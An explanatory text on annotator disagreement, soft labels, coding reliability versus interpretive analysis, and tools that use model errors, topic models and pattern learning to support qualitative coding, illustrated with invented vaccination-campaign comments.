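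The pattern of choices settled at about 15 workers per sentence. At that rate, 300 vaccination comments would take 4,500 readings, more than reading all 4,000 unlabeled comments once. A yes-or-no label may need fewer people than a long list of relations, but the amount of labeling is still a serious obstacle. Basile and colleagues list it among the main drawbacks of their own proposal, perspectivism. In the weak form of perspectivism, a project collects many opinions and then reduces them to one label, while in the strong form it keeps the separate opinions throughout training or testing.

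If six of ten people label the scan comment "mistrust", a majority vote turns this into a plain "mistrust". The training loss is then −ln(q), where q is the model's probability of mistrust, and training pushes q toward 1. A soft label keeps the proportions, and the loss becomes

−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.6. The office can aim for the same target by putting ten copies of the comment in the training set, six with one label and four with the other. It can also draw one of the ten labels at random on each pass through the data, a method that *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares with soft labels. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 study in which soft labels and separate copies both did better than more complicated methods.

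Scoring has to change too. Suppose one model gives the scan comment a 0.95 probability of mistrust and another gives it 0.45. Scored against the majority label, only the first model is correct. The Manhattan distance instead adds up the gaps between a model's probabilities and the readers' proportions. It is |0.95 − 0.6| + |0.05 − 0.4| = 0.70 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, so the second model describes the readers better.

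### How well models predict disagreement

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition that tested such methods. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict how the labels for each item would be distributed, and the other was to predict which label each person would choose. For individual people, these were the errors of the best system and of a baseline that always guessed the most common label:

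| Dataset | Who labeled it | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in social media replies, nine languages | 506 people, about five per reply | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm in responses, rated 1 to 6 | 872 people, four to six per response | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Four people, with written explanations | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | The same four people for every pair, with written explanations | 0.362 | 0.080 |

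For the two rating scales, the error is how far off the predictions are on average, as a fraction of the scale. For the others, it is the share of wrong predictions.

Only one team predicted individual readers' irony labels significantly better than the baseline. In predicting the share of readers who saw irony, the best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of that error is unavoidable with so few readers. If people in general were evenly split on a reply, the share in a group of five would still differ from one half by about 19 points on average.

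The gains were much larger on the two datasets with explanations, and Leonardelli and colleagues report that explanations consistently helped. But those datasets also had only four labelers, whose habits are easier to learn. If a system can read a person's explanation of the item it is predicting, the explanation may also reveal the label.

Examples of a person's earlier labels greatly helped the systems built on large language models, while age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. Smaller models, however, gained from such details, especially nationality and ethnicity. The health office could use these methods to predict how its present staff would label a comment. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition provides no evidence about how well the methods would work for a new employee.

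Later studies show that the benefit of soft labels depends on the data and the metric. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty*, soft labels raised accuracy more on ambiguous images than on clear ones. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), a model trained on ordinary labels had the highest F1 score, 0.616 against 0.589 to 0.607 for soft labels, but soft labels gave a closer fit to the spread of people's choices. F1 is calculated against a single list of right answers, so a model's score does not improve when it correctly predicts that readers will disagree.

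*Beyond Hard Labels* cites research that found only a partial match between the variation in language models' labels and human disagreement. If the office saved money by having a model label each comment many times instead of paying many readers, the labels might not accurately show how much readers would disagree.

### The reasons behind a label

A soft label of 0.6 shows what share of people chose "mistrust" but not why. One pair of questions in the competition asked "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" On the scale from −5 to 5, the four labelers gave the pair −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, isn't close to any of their ratings. The full set of ratings is more informative, but it doesn't show why two labelers gave negative ratings and two gave positive ones. Perhaps some treated both questions as asking about a close encounter, while others thought that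 a person could see a spacecraft without seeing its crew. Only the labelers' written explanations could show whether they reasoned this way.

A and B may also have read the 30 comments they both labeled "mistrust" differently. A may have noticed suspicion about money where B noticed doubt about the clinic's competence, and a kappa of 1 would not show that difference. McDonald and colleagues warn that coders who agree on a code may still interpret it differently, and that those differences can be valuable.

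The result also depends on who reads the comments. Munir and colleagues describe a system that lets developers choose the makeup of a simulated jury, and changing the jury changed 14% of the system's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. They also cite research in which people were much more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. Keeping each person's labels makes such patterns visible, but learning what those people noticed that others missed requires an interview or a written reason.

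Even methods that welcome disagreement can discard an unusual reader. Aroyo and Welty classify workers as low quality if they keep disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agree with any other worker. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but if only one of the health office's ten readers grew up in the neighborhood around the Riverside clinic, it might flag that reader too. The researcher would want to talk to that reader before removing their labels.

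Some projects collect reasons along with labels. In an earlier project, Plank asked annotators to write free-text reasons, and Munir and colleagues recommend letting people discuss disputed items and treating their reasons as data. Collecting reasons brings labeling closer to interpretive research, but somebody still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

### When interpretive researchers seek agreement

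Qualitative researchers disagree about whether kappa has any place in their work. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, trace much of this to the fact that thematic analysis is a group of methods with different aims:

- Coding reliability methods treat coding as something that people can get right or wrong. Several coders apply a fixed codebook independently, and high agreement counts as evidence of quality.
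- Codebook methods also use a structured list of codes, often so that a team can divide the work and meet a deadline. But they accept that the researcher shapes the result, and they don't usually measure agreement.
- Reflexive thematic analysis has no codebook, and one researcher is enough. The researcher's background is a resource for noticing meaning, so there is no neutral coding for a second person to reproduce.

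For this third kind, Braun and Clarke call attempts to demonstrate coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They object to reviewers who demand a reliability check in every study, and describe one who told them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias.

McDonald and colleagues recommend measuring agreement if team members will code different parts of the material, if they are applying codes chosen in advance, or if the findings depend on counts. They consider agreement of little use when codes are only a step toward a theory, or when a single researcher has spent years with a community. They warn that it can do harm when the study is trying to recover a minority's reading. In their sample of papers from two major conferences on computing and human behavior, about one in nine qualitative papers reported a statistical measure of agreement, though about two-thirds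 described some form of agreement between researchers.

Published studies follow both approaches. In *Identifying and resolving ethical challenges related to the enrollment of black individuals*, a study of medical research on kidney disease, two people coded interviews with a framework based on three ethical principles, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86. In *Portraying Animal Cruelty*, a reflexive analysis of Australian news reports, one person coded all the articles without a codebook, developed six themes, and merged them into three after noticing that they overlapped. Kappa suits the first study because both coders were sorting passages under principles fixed in advance, whereas the themes in the second study were its findings.

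Measuring agreement can also help start a discussion. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching* used agreement scores to decide what to discuss and how to revise the codes. If A and B were working on the interpretive project, the 0.39 would matter less to them than the list of 30 comments behind it.

### What interpretive researchers ask for instead

Readers of an interpretive study need a way to judge it without an accuracy score. The most basic requirement is that the researcher quotes enough of the comments, with enough context, for readers to see whether they support the interpretation. Braun and Clarke therefore want journals to allow longer articles and keep the quotations in the main text.

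The researcher should also look for negative cases, passages that do not fit the account. If the claim is that people distrust the campaign because the health service neglected them earlier, the researcher should look for writers who were neglected but trust the campaign, and for writers who got excellent care but distrust it. Such comments may narrow the claim or show that it is wrong.

Reflexivity involves examining how the researcher's experiences affect the analysis, as well as stating their job and background. Braun and Clarke describe a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong by Ho and colleagues. Ho had employed such workers and had once been a junior nurse. Ho wrote down how these experiences affected the analysis, imagined being in the situations that participants described, and searched the interviews for similar and contrary accounts. For the vaccination comments, a researcher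 who used to work for the health service might notice that they keep reading complaints about phone calls as unfair to busy staff. If they write this down, they and their readers can check whether it has affected the themes.

Other checks bring in more people or more evidence. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) lists long engagement with the material, notes on the researcher's own thinking, collaborative coding, and triangulation, which means comparing different sources or researchers. In the kidney disease study, researchers sent participants a summary of the findings to see whether it matched their experience, a step called member checking. In *Lessons learned from concerned significant others*, a study of relatives and others close to young adults with opioid addiction, two team members who had not coded any data reviewed every theme and its supporting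 quotations.

These checks have limits. Participants may reject an account that is accurate but unflattering, and colleagues who share the researcher's assumptions may miss the same things. Reviewers who see only the chosen quotations cannot know what the researcher left out. The study is easier to check if others can read the original comments, though privacy rules will often prevent this.

### Whether anything goes

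A skeptic may reasonably worry that if there is no correct label, a researcher can read whatever they like into the comments and nobody can prove them wrong. Agreement between independent coders would at least show that the reading was not just one person's. McDonald and colleagues give the same reason for using several coders, since researchers tend to find what they expect.

But a reading can fail without an answer key. Take three readings of "Three months I waited for a scan, and now you ring me twice a week about a jab":

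- The writer is afraid of needles. Nothing in the comment supports this.
- The calls annoy the writer, who has no view about the vaccine. This fits "twice a week" but leaves the scan unexplained.
- The writer thinks that the service pursues its own targets and neglects patients. This explains why the writer set the wait beside the calls, though it goes further beyond the words.

The third reading is better supported than the second, but the researcher can test it against other comments. If it is right, people who waited a long time for care should often mention the calls and the wait together, and object to the calls for different reasons than people who got care quickly. If both groups complain about the calls in the same terms, the second reading becomes more plausible. The researcher can look for these comments with a search or a topic model, which groups comments by the words they share.

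A good theme is also open to challenge because it makes a claim. Braun and Clarke give the example "weight-loss activity as good for every woman", from Tischner's study of stories that participants had completed. Someone could dispute it by finding stories in which a woman has no wish to lose weight. "Barriers to talking about stress", a heading from another study that they criticize, is much harder to dispute because it only names a topic. Braun and Clarke think a thematic analysis can be done badly, and their paper lists ten common problems in published analyses, most of which concern studies that cited their own method.

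Agreement between coders doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct. Two coders can share a prejudice, or can agree because they saw the same model's suggestions, and their kappa would be high in either case.

Two careful researchers may produce different accounts of the same 5,000 comments, both with good evidence, and there may be no way to choose between them. That can be acceptable for a question such as what mistrust means to the people who wrote the comments, since each account may describe something real that the other misses. It is not acceptable for a claim about numbers. If a researcher writes that a third of the comments mention money, another person using the same definition should get about the same figure. That claim needs a clear code, a second reader and a measure of agreement, even if the study's other findings do not.

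## Using a model to find passages that need interpretation

The university researcher has time to study only about 200 of the 5,000 comments closely, and needs to find the ones that would most improve their own interpretation. They can do this with much the same software as active learning, which picks the comments whose labels most improve a classifier. One way is to train a model to predict something about each comment and then read the ones it gets wrong.

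### An arcade game with Facebook comments

Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*, tried this with reactions on Facebook. They started from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between explaining a culture and explicating it. Explaining means finding the rules that people follow, ideally so exactly that a stranger who applied them could pass for a local. Explicating means interpreting what a situation means to the people in it, even when it has several meanings at once. Geertz illustrated this with a wink, an example he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of the wink would include only the contraction of an eyelid, while a thick description would include whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of somebody else's wink.

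A "haha" under a Facebook post raises the same question, since people click it out of amusement, sarcasm or despair. The team collected 128 million comments from 71,000 public Danish pages and looked for people who had both commented on a post and clicked one of five reactions to it: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". Keeping only posts and comments of at least 50 characters left 700,000 cases. "Love" was the most common reaction, so they balanced the data by deleting cases at random, leaving 35,000 for each reaction and 175,000 in total. With five equally common reactions, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

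They trained a neural network on 80% of these cases. Its only input was the words of the comment, with more weight on words that were rare in other comments. It had no information about word order or about the post. It predicted the reaction correctly in 51% of the remaining cases.

Colleagues from the lab, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, then played against the network on a home-made arcade machine. They read the post and the comment without the author's name or the rest of the thread. In five days they made 188 guesses and got 52% right, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

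Neither the network nor the ethnographers predicted Facebook users' reactions well, but the network partly succeeded in making the same mistakes as the ethnographers. Both guessed "angry" when the answer was "sad" in 22% of cases, and both almost never confused "angry" with "love". But the ethnographers guessed "love" too often and were right only 37% of the time when they did, probably because "love" is at least seven times as common as any other reaction on the real pages.

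Munk and colleagues were most interested in finding situations worth interpreting. When the network correctly predicted "angry" for a comment about a burglary at a clubhouse, there was little to interpret. It wrongly predicted "angry" for a comment that mocked a prince's complaints about his title, and "love" for one about running through a pile of autumn leaves. Both writers had clicked "haha". The first may have been expressing contempt, and the second may have felt silly admitting to a childish pleasure, though the comment alone doesn't confirm this. Another person clicked "haha" under the news that a driver had died after a crash.

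The network helped the ethnographers find these comments but did not interpret them. Munk and colleagues argue that using it this way doesn't require knowing how it arrived at its predictions. Ethnographers can't fully explain how they came to understand a place either, but they can check their interpretation with the people who live there.

### How far the examples support the method

Madsen, Munk and Søltoft (2023) recall in *Friction by Machine* that the team set out to test whether a network could do interpretive work, and that the results led them to see wrong predictions as useful. They now call this "algorithmic friction", a clash between expectation and data that makes people slow down and think again. Because the idea came after the experiment, the published comments, five predicted correctly and five incorrectly, illustrate it but do not test it.

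The paper describes the five wrong predictions as randomly selected, but the writer had clicked "haha" in all five. "Haha" accounts for about a fifth of the network's mistakes, so the chance of drawing five in a row is well under 1 in 1,000. The team probably drew them from the "haha" mistakes, where irony is most likely. Other mistakes, such as confusing "sad" with "angry" under a report of a burglary, may not point to anything interesting.

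Selecting the cases the network gets wrong also doesn't narrow the search much when it is wrong half the time. About 35,000 cases were left for testing, so a researcher would still have to read some 17,000.

Rettberg (2022), in *Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology*, tried the method on the actions that fictional characters take with machine vision technologies in 500 artworks, films, novels and video games. A simple algorithm, which classifies each case by comparing it with the most similar ones, used only information about the character to predict whether an action was active or passive. The actions it predicted correctly were mostly unemotional, and the technology served as a plain tool. The ones it got wrong were more ambivalent and emotional, with more complex power relations between character and technology. Rettberg concludes that the method works outside social media and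 without a neural network, but that researchers still need to learn which kinds of data it suits.

A wrong prediction in Rettberg's test means a character did something unusual for characters of that kind. This differs from ambiguity but may interest a critic just as much.

The researcher could test the method on a small sample of the vaccination comments. They could draw 50 comments that a model got right and 50 that it got wrong, shuffle them, and ask a colleague who doesn't know how the model did on each one to mark those that need interpretation. If the colleague marks about as many in each group, the researcher could just as well choose comments at random.

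### Looking for ambiguity directly

A comment that two coders read differently may need interpretation. In *Using Machine Learning to Support Qualitative Coding in Social Science*, Chen, Drouhard and colleagues (2018) propose training models to find such comments instead of predicting codes. A classifier needs settled categories and many examples of each, but a researcher's categories keep changing, and a code that fits only three comments may be the most important one.

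This can only work if different readers find the same passages ambiguous. To test this, the team took 45 tweets about Hillary Clinton from February 2016 that experienced coders had already sorted into five codes, such as support, criticism and neutral. The coders had judged 30 of the tweets ambiguous and 15 clear. Then 41 crowdworkers coded all 45 and marked the ones they found ambiguous. They marked 46% of the tweets the coders had judged ambiguous and 31% of those judged clear.

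The workers also disagreed more where the coders had disagreed. On a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over the five codes) to 1 (everyone chose the same code), their agreement averaged 0.38 on the tweets the coders had disagreed on and 0.63 on the clear ones. So one group's difficulties help predict another's, but only moderately.

The same team had built this idea into software, which Drouhard, Chen and colleagues describe in *Aeonium*. Aeonium trains a separate classifier on each of two coders' labels and runs both on the uncoded tweets. It then shows the coders the tweets on which the classifiers most confidently disagree. This resembles query by committee, except that each classifier represents one coder. When it works, a disagreement means that the two coders would probably read the tweet differently, whereas an ordinary committee may disagree only because it was trained on too few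 examples.

It is not clear that the software worked. In one study, 39 students each coded tweets with a partner from the research team. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 on the tweets the software had picked as ambiguous and 0.77 on random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The students also didn't revise the codes' definitions or keywords significantly more often while working on the picked tweets. The classifiers had probably learned too little, since the software made its predictions from a single round of 20 tweets.

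The students liked the screen that listed their disagreements and said it made them reflect on their own readings. But that screen compares codes that people have already assigned, so it needs no prediction. Two researchers with the vaccination comments could get much of the same benefit by coding 100 comments separately and discussing the ones they coded differently.

### Why a prediction can be wrong

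Suppose the health office's form also asked people whether they planned to get the vaccine. The researcher trains a model to predict each writer's answer from the comment and reads the mistakes. They will find at least four kinds:

| Cause | Example | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The writer who waited three months for a scan answered "yes" | Interpret the comment and look for others like it |
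| Missing context | "Same as last March, then" refers to something the model has no record of | Find out what happened last March |
| Wrong label | Someone thanked the nurses, asked for the first free appointment and ticked "no" by accident | Set the comment aside |
| Weak model | "I'd be a fool not to" contains "fool" and "not", so a word-counting model predicts "no" | Set it aside or use a better model |

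All four occurred in the studies above. Almost 60% of the crowdworkers who coded the Clinton tweets named limited context as a reason for ambiguity, and about half said that the target of an opinion was unclear. The experienced coders also disagreed about a few tweets that they later judged clear, and most of these disagreements arose because one coder had not been paying attention. Munk and colleagues concede that software trained to detect satire might have predicted some of the reactions that their network got wrong.

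A passage that a model misreads for lack of context can be as valuable as an ambiguous one, because it gives the researcher a reason to consult people who know the background. Li and Abramson (2025), in *Ethnography and Machine Learning*, describe machine learning as strong on scale and weak on social context, and ethnography as the reverse. If so, ethnographers can add the most where a model failed for lack of context.

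Passages that a model predicts correctly can also be interesting. In one Facebook comment that the team considered unambiguous, the writer says that someone called Bimse agrees about the Christmas present of the century. The "love" reaction was easy to predict, but a reader might still wonder who Bimse is and why the writer speaks for them. People do many meaningful things in predictable ways, and a researcher who reads only the model's mistakes will miss them.

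### What better models do to the method

The Facebook network only counted words. A current language model would very probably predict more of the reactions correctly, which changes how useful the remaining mistakes are for finding ambiguous comments. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are ambiguous and the other 700 are clear. A weak model, about as accurate as the Facebook network, gets 55% of the clear comments and 40% of the ambiguous ones right. A strong model gets 95% and 50% right.

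| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments it gets wrong | 315 | 35 |
| Ambiguous comments it gets wrong | 180 | 150 |
| Share of its mistakes that are ambiguous | 36% | 81% |
| Ambiguous comments it gets right | 120 | 150 |

The share of ambiguous comments among the weak model's mistakes is only slightly higher than in a random sample, where it would be 30%. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, and most of them are on ambiguous comments. But reading only its mistakes would miss half of the ambiguous comments, because a prediction can be right by luck. If half the people who write a certain kind of comment plan to get vaccinated, even the best possible model will predict correctly for only half of them.

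Giving the model more information could also make the list less useful. A model with access to everything a person had posted might correctly predict the scornful "haha" at the prince because the person always mocks the royal family. The comment would then drop off the list, even though it would be no easier to interpret.

With a strong model, it therefore makes more sense to look at the probabilities than at the mistakes. The researcher would read the comments to which the model gives about 50% "yes" and 50% "no". An office should avoid labeling these same comments if more labels won't resolve them.

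The researcher could also run several language models and read the comments on which the models disagree, since the experts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also agreed less often on such texts. This would still leave out any comment with a second meaning that all the models miss.

Models were still making instructive mistakes as of 2025. Irony, the source of the best Facebook examples, remained hard to predict in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe.

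### Topic models and computational grounded theory

A researcher can use prediction only when the text comes with something to predict, such as an emoji or a ticked box. If there is only text, software can group it by the words that occur together. The most common tool for this is a topic model, usually latent Dirichlet allocation.

A topic, in this sense, is a list of words with a probability for each. The model treats every comment as a mixture of topics, so the probability of finding a word in a comment is

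P(word in comment) = Σ (topic's share of the comment × P(word in topic)), summed over all topics.

Suppose a comment's mixture is 70% one topic, in which "phone" has a probability of 0.04, and 30% another, in which it has a probability of 0.01. Then the probability that any given word in the comment is "phone" is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the words in the comments. Nobody has to label the comments, but the researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance.

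The model produces two tables. One gives the probability of each word in each topic, and the other gives each topic's share of each document. *Humanistic interpretation and machine learning* (Pääkkönen and Ylikoski, 2020) gives an example from news articles. The most probable words in one topic are "police", "court", "state", "two" and "case", and one of the articles is 62% this topic. A person still has to read the words, and the articles with the largest shares of the topic, to decide that it is about crime.

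Topic models ignore word order, so they treat "the clinic rushed the patient" and "the patient rushed the clinic" as the same. *Transforming Unstructured Text into Data with Context Rule Assisted Machine Learning (CRAML)* (2023) points out that they also assign all of the text to topics, even if the researcher cares about only a small part of it. Choosing the number of topics that best predicts the words may also produce topics that make little sense to a reader.

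Pääkkönen and Ylikoski find that social scientists take two attitudes to these models, sometimes within one paper. Some treat a topic as a measurement of something that exists in the texts. For instance, DiMaggio and colleagues modeled 7,958 American newspaper articles about public funding for the arts and interpreted three of their 12 topics as ways of framing arts funding as a conflict. The share of words from those topics rose sharply in 1988 and 1989, which coincided with known controversies.

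Others use the model only to decide what to read. Törnberg and Törnberg wanted to study how people on a Swedish forum connected Islam and feminism. They ran a model with 20 topics on 12,796 posts, and 17 of the topics mixed words about both. Choosing topics therefore hardly narrowed the search, but the model also ranked the posts within each topic, and the researchers read the most representative ones. From that reading they concluded that people on the forum used gender inequality to criticize Islam.

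The sociologist Laura Nelson combined computation and reading in a method called computational grounded theory. Grounded theory is an older approach in which researchers build a theory from the data instead of testing one they already have. Nelson's version has three steps, and the vaccination researcher could follow them like this:

1. Pattern detection. The researcher runs a topic model on all 5,000 comments and notices a topic with the words "months", "wait", "phone" and "again".
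2. Close reading. They read the comments that contain most of this topic and come to think that the writers resent calls from a service that had kept them waiting.
3. Confirmation. They use a separate computational check to see whether the pattern holds in the comments they did not read, for example whether people who mention a long wait also complain about the calls more often than others do.

Nelson used topic models to compare the political principles of women's movements in New York and Chicago. The last step guards against patterns that come only from one algorithm or a biased reading. It can confirm that waiting and calls go together, but not that the writers feel neglected, which is the researcher's interpretation of why they go together.

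### Letting the researcher's codes shape the groups

A topic model groups comments without information about what the researcher is looking for. *Scholastic* (Hong, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier interviews in which scholars worried about this. One doubted that suggestions would help, since the machine "doesn't know what my research questions are". Many were still willing to let software choose what they read next, because they could not read everything, but they preferred to make some progress on their own first.

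Scholastic follows that order. The scholar reads some documents, chosen at random or by hand, highlights passages and gives them codes. They also pick the important words in each passage and can group codes into categories. When they press a button, the software regroups all the documents and words, keeping the words chosen for the same code together. The scholar can then pick a group of words and get the 30 documents in which it is most likely to occur.

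In the vaccination comments, the researcher might code a passage "treated as a number" and pick the words "target" and "list". The software might group these with "quota" and "reminder", which the researcher had not thought of, and show comments that contain them.

The software displays the documents as a map with regions. It shows no keywords for the regions because Hong and colleagues feared that a label such as "meat dishes" would determine in advance what a scholar noticed. Two interpretive researchers each spent 90 minutes using it to study how bloggers told stories about relationships in 2,615 recipe posts. One made up names for the regions, such as "Meat-topia", and used them to remember where to return. The other enjoyed exploring the map and relied on its previews of the posts, but chose the first ten documents to code at random.

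Only one of them had time to see the documents regrouped, which took 11 minutes. This person expected posts with the same code to move together, but they remained scattered. That may disappoint a user, but it can also be informative because it shows that the code joins posts with little vocabulary in common. Two short sessions can't show whether the software leads to a better interpretation. The software could also narrow the reading, because a scholar who keeps asking for documents related to their codes will see more and more of what they already expected. Scholastic's random sampling helps protect against that.

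### Justifying the selection to other people

Readers of an interpretive study often can't tell whether the author picked passages to fit the conclusion. Coding was meant to help, but the sociologist Richard Biernacki tried to retrace three well-known coding studies and reported that the researchers had applied the categories unsystematically, in ways that suited their theories. Some sociologists now hope a topic model will do better, because it counts words before anyone interprets them.

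Pääkkönen and Ylikoski think this hope is partly right. A model can turn up patterns that a reader would not have looked for, and it gives the researcher an explicit rule for choosing passages. If a researcher reports reading the ten comments with the highest share of each topic, other people can run the same model on the same data, read the same comments and object. The model's output cannot settle which interpretation is right, since two people can read the same topic differently and each has to go back to the texts to argue the case. But Pääkkönen and Ylikoski think an interpretation becomes more objective when others can see how the researcher reached it and can criticize it, even if they never agree.

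The same reasoning applies to wrong predictions. Reading 100 mistakes drawn at random is a better defense against the suspicion of cherry-picking than reading the most interesting ones, and it would have made the Facebook examples more convincing.

To check the work, other people need access to the texts, but the health office may be unable to share comments in which people describe their illnesses. They must also understand the model well enough to question its settings. Rerunning the model reproduces only the reading list, and the reading remains as hard to retrace as before. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski add that the technical apparatus can make a weak interpretation look objective to people who don't know the method.

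A researcher can also cherry-pick the model. DiMaggio and colleagues made five models with different numbers of topics and chose the one that most clearly showed what they were studying, the portrayal of government support for the arts as problematic. They reported this choice and backed it with a statistical comparison, so readers can judge it. A less careful team could try 50 models and report only one, and readers would not know about the others.

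People who use topic models make many such choices. In *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation*, Schofield, Wu and colleagues (2025) talked to 15 practitioners who explore large text collections with these models. The practitioners found that they had to diagnose problems specific to their own material and needed control over how to clean the data and set the parameters. These findings made the researchers doubt whether automation is a useful goal for such tools. *User Ex Machina* (2021), which used simulation to study how topic models respond to users' changes, also recommends letting people intervene throughout the process and showing them the effect of each change.

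Researchers who have more control over the model also have more decisions to record. For example, if routine cleaning removes place names from the comments before the model runs, "Riverside" disappears, and the researcher may lose the topic that would have led them to the angriest group of writers. Someone who repeats the analysis with the names left in may get a different set of comments to read, and will know why only if the researcher recorded that step.

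## How the person's categories change during the work

A person's categories also change while they read. When the health office began, staff labeled a comment "mistrust" if the writer doubted the vaccine or the motives behind the campaign. After a few hundred comments, they had read many from people who didn't mention vaccines but were still angry about how a hospital had treated a parent. They started labeling those comments "mistrust" too, without deciding to change the definition. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution and warn that it makes labels inconsistent.

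Specialists' categories also change. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes nine machine-learning experts who labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 labels per person changed. Random slips would go in both directions about equally often, but six of the nine experts changed labels significantly more often in one direction, so their definitions had probably shifted.

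### Conflicting labels in a classifier's training data

For the health office, a definition that changes during labeling is a defect. Suppose staff have labeled 60 comments about past bad care, the first 20 as "no mistrust" and the later 40 as "mistrust". Because the comments use much the same words, the classifier's best fit is to give each one a probability of "mistrust" of about 0.67. It would learn the same probability if a third of readers disagreed with the rest, although the staff now all agree. Uncertainty sampling may then keep selecting similar comments for labeling, even though staff no longer find them hard to label.

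When a category's definition changes, scoring against the old labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the 500 held-out comments include 50 labeled "mistrust" under the old definition, and the new one would add 25 more. A classifier that applies the new definition without error flags all 75. Measured against the old labels, its precision is 50/75, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.80.

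Better instructions at the start wouldn't fully prevent this, because the office's staff can't write a rule about a kind of comment they haven't seen yet. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, also point out that comprehensive guidelines often take too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple.

The simple fix is to relabel the early comments. Staff can relabel a random 50 first and go through the rest only if many labels change. If a language model does the labeling, the office can rewrite the instruction and have the model relabel all the comments for a few dollars, but people still have to redo the held-out labels used to score the model.

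Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labeling, which makes relabeling easier by letting people postpone decisions. In Amershi's example, someone sorting items into "cat" and "not cat" comes across lions and cat posters. They put these into separate groups, with tags such as "lions", inside one of the two main categories. Later they can move, merge or split whole groups. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items. People revised more labels and labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with ordinary labeling, and they preferred the structured method. Labeling more consistently does not necessarily make the labels more accurate, since a person can apply a poor definition consistently.

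With this method, the office's staff would have put the 20 early comments in a group called "bad care in the past" and could now move the whole group to "mistrust" in one step. They would also have noticed sooner that they had to make a decision.

In *DynamicLabels*, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for revising the set of labels itself, using feedback from crowdworkers. In a study with 16 participants, the tool helped people spot conflicts and edge cases they might have missed.

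### When "mistrust" splits in two

For the university researcher, the change in definition may be the most valuable thing to come out of the reading. Two more invented comments show how it could happen:

- "They'd sell us tap water if they could patent it."
- "In 2009 they told my mother it was nothing. I don't take their word now."

The researcher codes both comments as "mistrust". After forty such comments, they notice that people like the first commenter talk about companies they have never dealt with, while people like the second name a ward, a year or a relative. The two groups would also need different things to change their minds. Publishing the vaccine contract might reassure some of the first group but would do nothing for the person whose mother was sent home. So the researcher splits the code into "distrust of companies" and "memory of past mistreatment". The split already answers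 part of the research question, which is whom people distrust and since when.

The office could adopt the same two categories, but it would have different work to do:

| | Health office | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to split | Staff would answer the two kinds of comment differently | The distinction explains something in the comments |
| Earlier comments | Relabel the 100 or so marked "mistrust" and check the other 900 for cases that the old definition left out | Reread them to see whether they now mean something different |
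| A comment that fits both codes | Write a rule for it | Ask how the two are connected |
| The old code | Replace it | Keep it, with a note on what changed and why |
| Check | Calculate a new F1 score for each label | Look for comments that break the distinction |

Splitting the category also leaves the office with less data for each part. If its 50 held-out "mistrust" comments divide into 30 about companies and 20 about past mistreatment, each missed comment in the smaller group lowers that group's recall by five points. The office can't compare the new scores with the old 0.73 either, because the task has changed.

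The comment about the Riverside clinic being paid per jab fits neither code well, because it is about money but accuses a clinic that the writer may know personally. The office needs a rule for such comments, and almost any sensible rule will do if everybody follows it. The researcher, however, might conclude that "companies" was the wrong word and that these writers object to anybody who profits from their health. Or the researcher might find that the people suspicious of the payments are those who were treated badly at Riverside. In that case the two codes describe parts of one story, and the researcher may join them again.

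A researcher's definitions can also drift for bad reasons, such as tiredness or enthusiasm for the latest theme. A change is easier to defend if the researcher can name the comments that prompted it and it still makes sense when they reread the early comments. Reflexive thematic analysis depends on notes about what prompted such changes.

### PaTAT: patterns that a person can read and rearrange

In structured labeling, a person communicates with the model only through labels, so it isn't always clear what the model has learned, as *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* points out. PaTAT, the thematic analysis tool by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, shows what its model has learned as patterns of words.

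The user codes some items, and the software looks for patterns that match the items with that code but not the others. A pattern can include any form of a word, synonyms of a word, a part of speech such as "adjective", a type of entity such as a date or an organization, and a gap of any length. For the vaccination comments, one pattern might be "any form of 'pay' or a synonym of 'profit'". Another might be "a date, then anything, then a form of 'tell'", which matches the comment about the writer's mother.

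The software builds longer patterns out of shorter ones and drops any candidate that adds too few correct matches or too many wrong ones. It starts with the pattern that has the highest F1 score, then adds whichever pattern most improves the combined score, one at a time, up to a total of five. It gives each chosen pattern a weight and adds up the weights of the patterns an item matches, much as the simple classifier does with words. It repeats this process after every ten new annotations.

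The user can delete a pattern, require one, or choose which synonyms count. They can also highlight the phrase that justifies a code, which helps when the model chooses the right code for a bad reason. One participant saw that the software was relying on words such as "seems like", highlighted better ones, and thought the software improved quickly.

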